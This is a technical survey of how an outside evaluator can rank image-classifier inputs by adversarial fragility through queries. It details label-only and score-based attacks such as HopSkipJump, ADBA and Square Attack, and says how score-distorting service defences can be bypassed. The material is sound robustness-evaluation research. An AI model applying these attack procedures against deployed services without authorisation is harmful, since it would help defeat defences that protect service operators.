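# Ranking Inputs by Adversarial Fragility Without Access to Model Gradients

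## What makes one input fragile, and what an outsider can observe

An image classifier, now usually a neural network, assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as dog, ship or stop sign. Its input is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. It computes one score per class from these numbers, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. A standard formula, the softmax, rescales the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. People tend to read these as probabilities, and the largest is the model's confidence.

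Changing an image too slightly for a viewer to notice can often make a model misclassify it. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, by shifting each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. Models misclassify some images after a tiny change and others only after a visible one, so it makes sense to rank a model's inputs from most to least fragile. An evaluator could use that ranking to decide which predictions to distrust or where to focus testing. The best ways to compute it require access to the model's internals, which most people who depend on a model don't have.

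### How large is a small change?

The two most common measures of a perturbation's size in this literature are the L2 and L∞ norms. For a perturbation δ, where δᵢ is the change to the i-th number in the input, the L2 norm is the ordinary length √(Σδᵢ²). The L∞ norm is max|δᵢ|, the largest change to any single number.

The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same two changes differently by size. An image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 8/255 (eight of the 255 steps in which image files store brightness) is a change of size 0.031 in L∞ and 1.74 in L2. Changing only one number, from 0 to 1, has size 1 in both norms. The overall shift is therefore the smaller change under L∞ but the larger one under L2, so a fragility ranking means little without a stated norm.

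Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why small perturbations can change a model's output so much. In a linear model with n input features and weights of average magnitude m, moving every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. The perturbation's L∞ size is still ε, even when n is in the thousands. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is why a model can handle noisy inputs correctly and still fail on a deliberately chosen perturbation.

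The **minimum adversarial perturbation** of an input x is the smallest change, in a stated norm, that changes the prediction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write it as

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ such that k(x + r) ≠ k(x),

where k(x) is the predicted class. Other papers call it the input margin, the robust radius or pointwise robustness. Geometrically it is the distance from x to the decision boundary, the surface on which the two highest scores tie.

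Benchmarks usually report something coarser. They fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attacker may make, and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. That share is the **robust accuracy**. An input counts towards it exactly when the model classifies it correctly to begin with and its minimum exceeds ε. Six invented inputs show the arithmetic, with minima in L∞ steps of 1/255:

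| Input | Prediction | Minimum | Correct at budget 4? | Correct at budget 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 2 | no | no |
| B | right | 5 | yes | no |
| C | right | 7 | yes | no |
| D | right | 12 | yes | yes |
| E | right | 20 | yes | yes |
| F | wrong | 15 | no | no |

Ordinary accuracy is 5/6. Robust accuracy is 4/6 at a budget of 4 and 2/6 at a budget of 8. Input F never counts toward accuracy because its prediction is wrong, even though that prediction is hard to change. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gets the same totals with one condition instead of two, because it defines the minimum as the smallest change that causes a *misclassification*. That minimum is zero for F, which is already misclassified.

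The identity holds up in practice. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) estimated the minimum adversarial perturbation for 10,000 test images on each of a set of adversarially trained models, then counted the correctly classified images whose minimum exceeded 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the resulting share differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points from the same models' robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of attacks.

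Robust accuracy, however, does not preserve the order of the inputs. At a budget of 8, it is the same whether A's minimum is 2 or 7.9. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) proposed reporting a second number that keeps some of this information, the average minimum among inputs whose minimum falls within the budget. In the table, that is (2 + 5 + 7)/3, or about 4.7. A ranking keeps the full order and needs no budget.

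### Attacks bound the minimum from above, proofs from below

Computing the minimum exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, so in practice people estimate it, usually by attacking the network.

The classic attacks use the gradient: for each pixel, how fast the model's loss (a number that grows as the score for the right class falls behind the others) changes as that pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step. It moves every pixel by ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

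x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same sort, usually from a random starting point, and clips the picture back inside the budget after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

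In adversarial training, the developer uses these attacks to alter the current examples at each training step and trains on the altered versions, so that the model learns to keep its loss low at the worst point the attack can find. With PGD as the attack, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest adversary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images and found it farther away and flatter in adversarially trained networks. The training method mattered more than the architecture or the test accuracy. Fragility therefore depends on both the input and the model, and a ranking made for one model may not hold for its successor.

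If an attack changes the prediction with a perturbation of size 6, the smallest perturbation that changes it has size at most 6, and a better attack may lower that bound. A failed attack proves nothing, since the search may have missed a perturbation that works. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on the true figure.

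The slack can be large. The *DeepFool* attack treats the boundary as locally flat, steps to it, and repeats until the label changes. On one CIFAR-10 network it needed perturbations averaging 2.3% of the image's L2 length, while FGSM, which was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest perturbation, needed 12%. Part of that gap comes from the set-up, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM a single step size for the whole test set, the smallest that changed 90% of the predictions.

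A certificate proves that no perturbation up to some size changes the prediction, so that size is a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that would. These bounds tend to be conservative. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports an average gap of a factor of 3.4 between certified sizes and those PGD found for 82 digit images in a rotation-prediction task. It puts the usual gap in classification at a factor of two or more.

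An attack that overestimates every input's minimum perturbation by the same factor, such as three, leaves the ranking intact. The ranking can be wrong when the attack's estimates are close to the minimum for some inputs and far above it for others. One input is certain to be more fragile than another only if the upper bound on its minimum is below the lower bound on the other's. If one minimum is known only to lie between 2 and 6 and another between 4 and 12, either input could be the more fragile one.

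### What the evaluator can see

An evaluator who has the model's parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, has white-box access. Everyone else has black-box access, which covers a wide range of situations. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) gave an early scale of attackers, from those who know the network and its training data to those who have only a record of past inputs and outputs. Slightly finer distinctions are useful for ranking inputs.

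| The evaluator has | What they can do for one input | What that proves about its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| gradients | run FGSM or PGD, compute a certificate | upper and lower bounds |
| class scores | submit altered copies and follow the scores | an upper bound |
| labels | submit altered copies and wait for the label to change | an upper bound |
| recorded outputs | compare the input with others in the record | a very loose upper bound |
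| other models only | attack a surrogate | nothing |
| the input alone | measure the picture or the sentence itself | nothing |

A query is one submission to the target model, the model being tested. If the model returns class scores, an evaluator can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the scores change. Done naively, this takes more than 3,000 queries for a single CIFAR-10 gradient. A label gives far less information because it stays the same until the input crosses a decision boundary. With only labels, the evaluator has to find the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between a point on one side and a point on the other. Ten halvings shrink the interval about a thousandfold, but they locate the boundary along only one line.

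An evaluator who has only recorded outputs cannot query the model further, but can still put an upper bound on the smallest change that would alter an input's prediction. The bound is the distance to the nearest recorded input with a different label, since moving the input there would change its prediction. For photographs that distance is usually very large, so the bound is loose. An evaluator with no outputs from the target can attack a surrogate model that they have full access to and hope that its fragility ranking carries over to the target, or look for signs of fragility in the input itself.

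Without access to a network's gradients and parameters, an evaluator can no longer establish the lower bound. However many altered copies of an input the evaluator submits, an arbitrary network could behave differently at some untested point between them. Only knowledge of the network, or an assumption about how fast its outputs can change, rules that out. An outsider can therefore show that an input is fragile but not that it is safe. Black-box methods instead offer a **fragility score**, which is any number meant to rank inputs by fragility, whether or not it provides a bound.

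### Wrong, unsure, unusual and hard to learn

It is tempting to use an easier quantity as the fragility score. Several candidates sound like the same thing and aren't.

Being misclassified is one. Input F in the table is wrong and sturdy, while A is right and gives way at once.

Low confidence is a better candidate, because a small gap between the top two scores suggests a nearby boundary. But fragility also depends on how quickly the gap closes as the picture changes. Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs has a score gap of 5 on one cat picture, a confidence of 99.3%, and a gap of 1 on one dog picture, a confidence of 73%. Suppose also that the gap's gradient magnitudes, summed over all pixels, are 500 for the cat and 20 for the dog. If the boundary is roughly flat, the smallest L∞ change that flips the prediction is the gap divided by that sum, a formula from *DeepFool*. This gives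 0.01 for the cat (under three steps of 1/255) and 0.05 for the dog (nearly thirteen steps), so the cat picture is five times as fragile even though the network is more confident about it.

In a linear two-class model, confidence ranks inputs exactly by fragility because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network, confidence can misrank them. A theorem in Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, shows that for any score gap, loss and steepness, some classifier has an input with a larger gap, a smaller loss and steeper outputs nearby. The theorem doesn't establish how often trained networks have such inputs, and steep outputs need not change the label. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the score gap closely tracked the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label in most of the adversarially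 trained models they tested, with correlations of up to 0.86, but tracked it poorly in two.

Rounding can also prevent an outsider from ranking inputs by confidence. For a CIFAR-10 network in *ADS-C* (2026), the median top-class probability is above 0.99999, so a service that rounds to four decimals would return the same confidence for at least half of the test images.

An atypical input is one that looks unlike the rest of its class. This depends only on the data, so an atypical picture can still sit deep inside the region the model assigns to its label. Ordinary pictures, such as a typical handwritten 1, can be easy to attack. When Papernot and colleagues attacked handwritten digits by switching pixels on, the 1s, 7s and 9s were easy to turn into something else and the 0s, 2s and 8s were hard.

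Finally, difficulty of learning is how late in training the model gets an example right, or how high the example's loss stays. An example learned early can still end up close to the decision boundary. The effort an attack takes is a separate property, because a long search can end in a tiny change to the input. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) sets out to predict how much optimization an attack needs, and explicitly separates this from the size of the perturbation.

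### Attackable, robust, and how to grade a ranking

Researchers have known that inputs differ in this way for about as long as the attacks have existed. Papernot and colleagues made 270,000 attempts to get a network to classify an image of one digit as another, altering at most 14.5% of the pixels, and about 2.9% of the attempts failed. They concluded that "some samples are harder to exploit than others" and wanted a measure that would predict a sample's vulnerability before anyone attacked it, but the one they proposed required the network's derivatives.

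Raina and Gales (2023) trained a detector for such inputs in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*. They call an input *attackable* if its minimum perturbation is below a low threshold, *robust* if it is above a much higher one, and neither if it falls in between. They use two thresholds because people disagree about which changes are imperceptible, and a single cut-off would hide that disagreement. The labels depend on the attack as well as the input. With FGSM, the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.39; with PGD, which finds smaller perturbations, they are 0.03 and 0.10. By the PGD thresholds (about 7.7 and 25.5 steps of 1/255), inputs A, B and C are attackable, and none of the six is robust.

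To grade a whole ranking, one compares it with the order of the minima, or of the best available estimates. **Rank correlation** does this with a number from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version takes the difference d between an input's two positions and computes, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's rank correlation, which Ngnawé and colleagues use, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. It gives different values from Spearman's for the same rankings, so the two should not be compared directly. Raina and Gales used Spearman's to check how much the choice of attack affects the ranking. The FGSM and PGD rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.84 to 0.95 across three networks on CIFAR-10.

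**Top-k precision** is the share of the k inputs with the highest fragility scores that are also among the k with the smallest minima. It measures only the fragile end of the ranking. Picking k inputs at random gives a precision of k/n on average.

The two grades can disagree about which ranking is better. From most to least fragile, the six inputs in the table are A, B, C, D, F, E. A method that returns C, A, B, D, F, E has a Spearman correlation of 0.83 and a top-2 precision of 0.5. A method that returns A, B, E, F, D, C has a correlation of 0.43 and a top-2 precision of 1. The second ranking is more useful to an evaluator who has time to inspect only two inputs, despite its lower correlation.

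## Attacking each input through queries

The most direct way to measure an input's fragility without gradients is to attack it. The evaluator submits altered copies of the input and uses the model's outputs to choose the next copies. The fragility score is either the size of the smallest successful perturbation the attack found within a fixed number of queries, or the number of queries the attack took to change the prediction within a fixed perturbation budget.

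More queries can only lower the smallest perturbation found. Ranking by query count takes fewer queries, since the attack stops at its first success, but it measures how long the search takes rather than how far the input must change. Suppose the smallest perturbation that fools the model is the same size for a cat picture and a dog picture. Among altered copies within the allowed perturbation size, one in a hundred fools the model about the cat, but only one in ten thousand fools it about the dog. A random search will need about 100 queries for the cat and 10,000 for the dog, so a ranking by query count will put them far apart.

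### Finding the boundary with labels alone

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective label-only attack on large networks for natural images. It starts from random noise that the model classifies differently from the original image, then moves towards the original step by step. Each step is a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original the same, followed by a small move towards the original. The attack keeps the new position if the label is still wrong, and otherwise discards the move and tries another. It adjusts the size of the sideways move so that about half of these moves leave the image misclassified, as expected if the boundary looks flat at that scale.

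With enough queries, this attack does about as well as one that uses gradients. On CIFAR-10, its median perturbation was about 2% shorter in L2 than DeepFool's. On three networks for ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it was 12% to 24% longer. Labels are therefore enough to estimate the minimum perturbation well. However, the attack needs many queries because it uses some of them to test moves that it then discards.

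*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses those wasted answers. A random move that restores the original label reveals something about which way the boundary faces, so HopSkipJump averages many such answers at one point. The L2 version attacks a picture x as follows.

1. **Start.** Blend x with random noise, raising the share of noise until the label changes.
2. **Find the boundary.** Run a binary search (repeated halving) along the line from x to the misclassified picture. At the paper's tolerance this takes 18 halvings for a CIFAR-10 picture. Call the resulting point z.
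3. **Estimate the normal**, the direction at right angles to the boundary. Submit B copies of z, each shifted a small distance in a random direction u. Give a copy φ = 1 if its label differs from that of x and φ = −1 if it doesn't. The estimate is v = Σ(φ − φ̄)u / (B − 1), where φ̄ is the average of the φ values.
4. **Step.** Move from z along v, further into the wrong class. In round t the first step to try is the distance from z to x divided by √t. Halve it until the new point is misclassified.
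5. **Repeat** from the binary search, using the new point.

The attack first steps away from the boundary, then reduces the perturbation with a binary search, which pulls the point back towards x along a different line and usually meets the boundary closer to x. If the line from x to z already meets the boundary at a right angle, the step and the search return the point to z, and progress stops. Chen and colleagues proved that a version with exact gradients converges to a point of this kind if the boundary is smooth enough. A curved boundary can have several such points, however, and the attack may settle on one that isn't the nearest to x.

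The estimate of the normal is also rough. B is 100 in the first round and grows with √t. For a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, 100 random directions give an estimate about 82 degrees from the true normal (a cosine of about 0.14). Its small component along the true normal is enough for the attack to make progress, but the attack needs many rounds. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries allow about five rounds and 20,000 allow a little over forty.

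The median L2 distances that Chen and colleagues report show how much those extra rounds matter. MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits.

| Images | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| MNIST | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
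| ImageNet (ResNet) | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet (ResNet) | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On MNIST, HopSkipJump has nearly levelled off by 5,000 queries. On ImageNet, it had not converged after 25,000, the most that Chen and colleagues allowed. When the attacker has to reach one particular wrong class, which is harder, HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10 to match two white-box attacks.

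### Spending fewer queries on each direction

Another family of label-only attacks searches over directions without using the normal. Under the L∞ norm, an attacker may change every number in the picture by the full amount, so a natural choice is to consider only directions that move each number up or down by the same step. The attack then searches for a good pattern of plus and minus signs. RayS, an attack from 2020, starts with all pluses, flips the signs in one block of the picture at a time, and keeps a flip if the boundary is closer in the new direction. The blocks get smaller as the search proceeds. RayS finds the distance to the boundary in each candidate direction by binary search, which takes about ten queries for an accuracy of 0.001.

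Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, pointed out that the search doesn't need these distances, because it only needs to know which of two directions is better. ADBA tries both directions at the same distance. If only one changes the label, that direction is better. If both change it, the trial distance was too large, and if neither does, it was too small, so the attack adjusts the distance and tries again. Suppose the boundary distances in the two directions are independent draws from one distribution. A trial at the median of that distribution then separates them half the time, so the comparison takes two trials on average, at two queries each. In experiments, the version that aims at the median used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison, close to the predicted four.

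On six ImageNet networks, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, this version of ADBA succeeded on at least 99.3% of images. It averaged 198 to 686 queries depending on the network, with medians of 115 to 273. RayS succeeded on nearly as many images, with averages of 470 to 1,244 queries. HopSkipJump succeeded on only 13% to 30%.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the HopSkipJump paper, where the attack's median L∞ perturbation on an ImageNet ResNet was 0.017 after 5,000 queries. For more than half of the images, then, the attack had found a perturbation well within a budget of 0.05. Wang and colleagues also attacked a 50-layer ResNet and allowed twice as many queries, but they report 12.7%. The two networks probably had different weights, and the implementations may have differed too. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't assume that an attack's published query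 count will hold on another model.

ADBA suits ranking because it makes no random choices. The same picture always gives the same query count, so chance doesn't affect which of two pictures comes first. But ADBA stops as soon as the perturbation fits the budget, so it gives a query count, and the last distance it tried can be far above the minimum.

More recent work addresses where a search starts and where it gets stuck. In *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe TtBA as returning to estimating the normal. It forms each new direction as a weighted mix of the current direction and the estimated normal, and uses the curvature of the boundary to detect and escape local optima. For ranking, escaping local optima could matter more than average speed, because a local optimum inflates the scores of only the inputs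 on which the search gets stuck.

Liu and colleagues' own attack chooses its first direction without using any queries. It splits the clean image into blocks, measures how much of each frequency they contain (with the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression), and draws a starting pattern of signs from those statistics. It then flips signs in regions that follow the pattern. RayS flips blocks of equal size, which can contain pixels that need to change in opposite directions, so their effects can cancel. The attack is designed for very small query budgets, under 100 in the paper's example, which leave few queries to correct a poor start.

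They also prove that, with enough queries, searches like RayS approach the sign of the true gradient, which is the direction FGSM uses. For randomly drawn sign patterns, the number of queries needed to guarantee a given alignment with the gradient grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Even FGSM's direction is only a rough guide to the minimum, as its comparison with DeepFool suggested.

### Following the class scores

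When the model returns class scores, the attacker can see progress before the label changes. Attackers usually track the margin f(x), which is the score of the original class minus the highest score among the other classes. The label changes when the margin falls below zero.

The simplest way to recover the gradient of f is by finite differences. For each number in the picture, the attacker submits one copy with that number raised by a small h and one with it lowered by h, and computes

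[f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is the direction that changes only the i-th number. At two queries per number, one full CIFAR-10 gradient costs 6,144. A 224 × 224 colour photograph needs 301,056. (Comparing each raised copy with the original roughly halves the bill, at some cost in accuracy.) An attack like PGD needs a fresh gradient at every step.

Random directions bring the cost down. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the standard estimate:

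ĝ = (1/m) Σ [f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)] / μ · uᵢ.

Each uᵢ is a random direction with normally distributed entries, and μ is a small step. The estimate moves towards uᵢ if the margin rises along that direction and away from uᵢ if the margin falls. The attacker chooses m, and the estimate takes m + 1 queries regardless of the picture's size.

Estimating the gradient through queries is less accurate than computing it. If f is roughly linear near x, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(m/(m + d)) for an image of d numbers. With m = 100 on CIFAR-10 that is 0.18, hardly better than the 0.14 that HopSkipJump gets from 100 labels. At the boundary, a label gives nearly as much information about direction as a score does. Unlike labels, scores are also informative away from the boundary, so an attack that uses them doesn't have to find the boundary first.

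Square Attack does not estimate gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues introduced it in *Square Attack* (2019), and it is the black-box attack in AutoAttack. For an L∞ budget ε, it works as follows.

1. Shift the whole picture by the full ε, in vertical stripes, choosing up or down at random for each stripe and colour.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, reset the shift inside the square to +ε or −ε at random.
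3. Submit the result. If the margin has fallen, keep the change, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

Each proposal uses one query. With a limit of 1,000 queries and an L∞ budget of 0.05, Javeri and colleagues found that this simple method succeeded on 99.4% of their CIFAR-10 images, averaging 112 queries per success. Against an ImageNet ResNet, it succeeded on 99.5% of images, averaging 134 queries. The L2 version, with a budget of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, succeeded on 87.8%, averaging 466 queries.

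Square Attack keeps the perturbation at the edge of the budget throughout, so it gives a query count but no useful distance. An evaluator who wants distances can run it again at other budgets. If it succeeds on an image at a budget of 32/255, five more runs, each halving the remaining range, will find the smallest budget, in whole steps of 1/255, at which it succeeds. At up to 1,000 queries a run, this search takes about as many queries as a moderately long HopSkipJump attack.

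*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes the search finer still by visiting pixels one at a time. It tries all eight ways of moving a pixel's three colours up or down by ε, and keeps the one that lowers the margin most. One pass over a CIFAR-10 picture takes 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 queries. To reach the important pixels early, it orders them by the gradient of a surrogate model. Trying only shifts of ±ε loses less than one might expect, because about 70% of the changes in 1,000 adversarial images produced by AutoAttack were already that size. The margin never rises during the search, which eventually reaches a point where changing any single pixel would not lower it further, though changing several together might.

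### How an unfinished search scrambles the order

Suppose two inputs have true minimum perturbations of 1.0 and 1.2, and the attack finds perturbations of 1.5 and 1.3. Both results are valid upper bounds, but the attack overestimates the minimum by 50% for the more fragile input and by only 8% for the other, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

If the evaluator knew that the attack never overshoots by more than a factor of 1.5, an input with an estimate of 1.3 would certainly be more fragile than one with an estimate of 2.0. It would not certainly be more fragile than one with an estimate of 1.5. But the evaluator can't know that factor without lower bounds on the minima.

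Between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median L2 distance fell by a factor of 1.7 on MNIST, 4.3 on CIFAR-10 and almost 12 on ImageNet, which suggests how far off an estimate from few queries can be. The ranking would stay the same if every image's estimate shrank by the same factor, but that seems unlikely, since each attack starts from its own random image and some get stuck. These attacks are usually evaluated by medians and success rates, which don't show how individual inputs are ordered.

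The evaluator can partly check the ranking with little extra computation by saving the smallest perturbation found for each input at 1,000 queries and again at 5,000, then computing the rank correlation between the two lists. A low correlation means that the ranking was still changing after 1,000 queries and that the earlier version was unreliable. A high correlation is weaker evidence, because an attack that is stuck in the same places at both times will also produce similar rankings. Restarting the attack from different noise and keeping the smaller perturbation for each input helps with this, but doubles the number of queries.

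Request limits can make ranking slow. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, ranking 1,000 pictures takes nearly eight days with 20,000 queries each, and a little over nine hours with 1,000 queries each. To find only the most fragile inputs, an evaluator could run 1,000 queries on every picture, then continue to 20,000 on the hundred that look most fragile. This cuts the total from 20 million queries to 2.9 million, but it will miss any fragile input for which the first 1,000 queries found only large perturbations.

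### Inputs that are still unbroken when the queries run out

HopSkipJump starts from a misclassified picture, so it always returns a perturbation and every input gets a rank, though that rank may be wrong. Attacks with a fixed budget can fail to find any adversarial perturbation. For example, we could attack the six inputs A to F from the earlier example, whose minima are in steps of 1/255, with a budget of 8 and a limit of 1,000 queries. The query counts are invented.

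| Input | Minimum | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 |
| B | 5 | 600 |
| C | 7 | 210 |
| D | 12 | not broken |
| F | 15 | not broken |
| E | 20 | not broken |

The evaluator learns only that D, E and F would each need more than 1,000 queries, if the attack could break them at all. No attack could, because their minima exceed the budget. With a limit of 500 queries, the attack would also have failed on B, although B's minimum is well inside the budget. When an attack fails, the evaluator can't tell whether the input is unbreakable or the search missed a way to break it.

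How the evaluator treats these inputs can change how accurate the whole ranking appears. The Spearman correlation with the true order is 0.88 if D, E and F share last place, but 0.5 if the evaluator drops them and leaves only A, C and B. Both numbers are correct, but someone who reports either one should also report how many inputs were unbroken and how the evaluator treated them.

Few inputs may survive the attack on an ordinary network, as the success rates above 99% show, but many can survive on an adversarially trained one. On the network that Mądry and colleagues trained, 46% of CIFAR-10 test images withstood the strongest white-box attack they tried, and a black-box attack with the same perturbation budget would probably leave at least as many unbroken. Nearly half of the inputs would then tie for most robust. Raising the budget breaks this tie, but many of the more fragile inputs then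 fall within a few queries, and their order is decided by chance.

Average query counts are also misleading, because papers commonly average over successful attacks only. In Javeri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, adding a defence cut the success rate of the L∞ Square Attack from 99.4% to 30.7%. Yet the average query count fell from 112 to 11, because the attacks that still worked were mostly very quick.

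### Services that distort their scores

That defence belongs to a group that leaves the model unchanged and alters the scores the service returns. The service still returns the right label, but the altered scores mislead a search that follows them. Inputs then look less fragile than they are to an evaluator who doesn't know about the defence.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length 6. Each interval contains alternating narrow bands. As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls in some bands and rises in the others. Suppose the true margin is 4 and the service reports 0.6. The attacker then finds a better picture, with a true margin of 3.1, but the service reports 0.87. A search that keeps only pictures that lower the reported margin would discard it.

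More queries don't necessarily help. Fu and colleagues prove a bound for a randomised version of the defence, in which each rule applies half the time. If the true margin starts at 6 or more and no single step can change it by more than 0.5, an ordinary search has at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding, however long it runs. Real attacks succeeded more often, so the conditions can't hold for every picture, but the defence still had a large effect. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet pictures that a WideResNet-50 still classified correctly after Square Attack with 2,500 queries and an L∞ budget of 0.05. AAA-linear is an earlier defence of the same type.

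| Version of Square Attack | No defence | AAA-linear | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 1.6 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| switches between lowering and raising the margin when stuck | 5.9 | 22.2 | 71.9 |
| accepts some worse pictures at a fixed rate | 36.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| accepts worse pictures less and less often | 58.1 | 61.9 | 60.9 |

The lower three rows are adaptive tests, in which the attacker changes tactics to suit the defence. AAA-linear fails badly in one of them because it reverses the slope within each interval, so an attacker who searches in the opposite direction succeeds. Dashed Line Defense holds up better, and Fu and colleagues treat 60.9% as its worst case.

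That figure deserves less weight than they give it. The attack behind it fails to break 58.1% of pictures even when there is no defence. It is a poor attack, so its failure against Dashed Line Defense is weak evidence about how a good adaptive attack would perform.

The top row matters most for ranking. The defence never changes a label, so it can't change any input's minimum adversarial perturbation. The standard attack succeeded on 98.4% of the pictures against the undefended network, and all the resulting adversarial pictures would also fool the defended one. At least 70% of the pictures therefore looked robust when attacked through the defended service, even though a perturbation within the budget was known to fool it.

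Javeri and colleagues' Gradient Confusion Defense goes further by using the model's own gradients to choose which scores to report. These scores keep the top class in place but point the attacker's estimated gradient away from the true one. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the success rate of the L2 Square Attack from 87.8% to 4.2%. Over ten ImageNet pictures, the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the altered scores ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees. If the attacker's search is well guided on one picture and gets almost no guidance on another, the defence can change the order of the inputs instead of shifting all their fragility scores equally.

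The adaptive tests of Gradient Confusion are also weak. One attack repeated each query ten times and averaged the answers, which works against random noise. Gradient Confusion is deterministic, so repeating a query gives the attacker no new information. This attack succeeded on 24.0% of images against an ImageNet transformer. The other attack reversed direction when it stalled, and succeeded on 30.1%. Plain Square Attack under the L∞ norm had already succeeded on 33.8% against the same kind of network. If the adaptive tests also used that norm, both attacks did worse than the one they were meant to improve on.

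An evaluator can get around both defences more simply by ignoring the scores and using only the labels. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence neither helps nor hinders a label-only attack, and the same should hold for Gradient Confusion, since it also preserves the label. Running HopSkipJump or ADBA on a sample of inputs is therefore also a way to test the service. If they break inputs that a score-based search failed to break with the same budget, the scores may be misleading, and a ranking that relies on them needs to be redone from labels. Defences that add random noise to the input are harder to get around this way, because the noise can change the label itself. In Fu and colleagues' tests of one such defence, the networks misclassified 2.5% to 4.3% of unattacked pictures at the higher noise level. Near the boundary, the same copy can get different labels on different queries,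 so a binary search that relies on a single query at each step can continue in the wrong half.

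## Sampling around an input without attacking it

An attack uses most of its queries to search for a point that fools the model. Methods that skip this search need fewer queries. They compute a fragility score from the model's outputs at the input or at random points around it. Most of them estimate the gap between the top two class scores, how quickly a perturbation can close that gap, or both.

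### Scores from a single query

The score that takes the least work to compute is the confidence margin, the gap between the two highest logits. An evaluator can also compute it from softmax probabilities, because log(p₁/p₂) equals that gap. This fails only if the service rounds the probabilities too coarsely.

Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. With two classes, entropy and the margin rank inputs identically, but with ten they can disagree. Suppose a model gives one picture probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for two classes and almost nothing for the rest, and gives another 0.55 for one class and 0.05 for each of the other nine. The first picture is close to a tie, but entropy ranks the second as more fragile (1.68 against 0.69). The margin is the more sensible score because an attacker needs only one wrong class to overtake the top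 one.

Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the smaller minimum adversarial perturbation also has the smaller margin. They prove that a model has this property exactly when, for every perturbation budget, some threshold on the margin perfectly separates the inputs whose predictions an attacker could change within that budget from the rest.

A network's last layer computes the logits as a linear function of internal features. If the weight vectors of all classes are equally far apart, the margin is proportional to the distance between the features and the nearest boundary in feature space. The margin should then rank inputs correctly if the earlier layers stretch distances to the boundary by the same factor for every input. An upper limit on the stretch isn't enough, because an input far from the boundary could still have a small margin.

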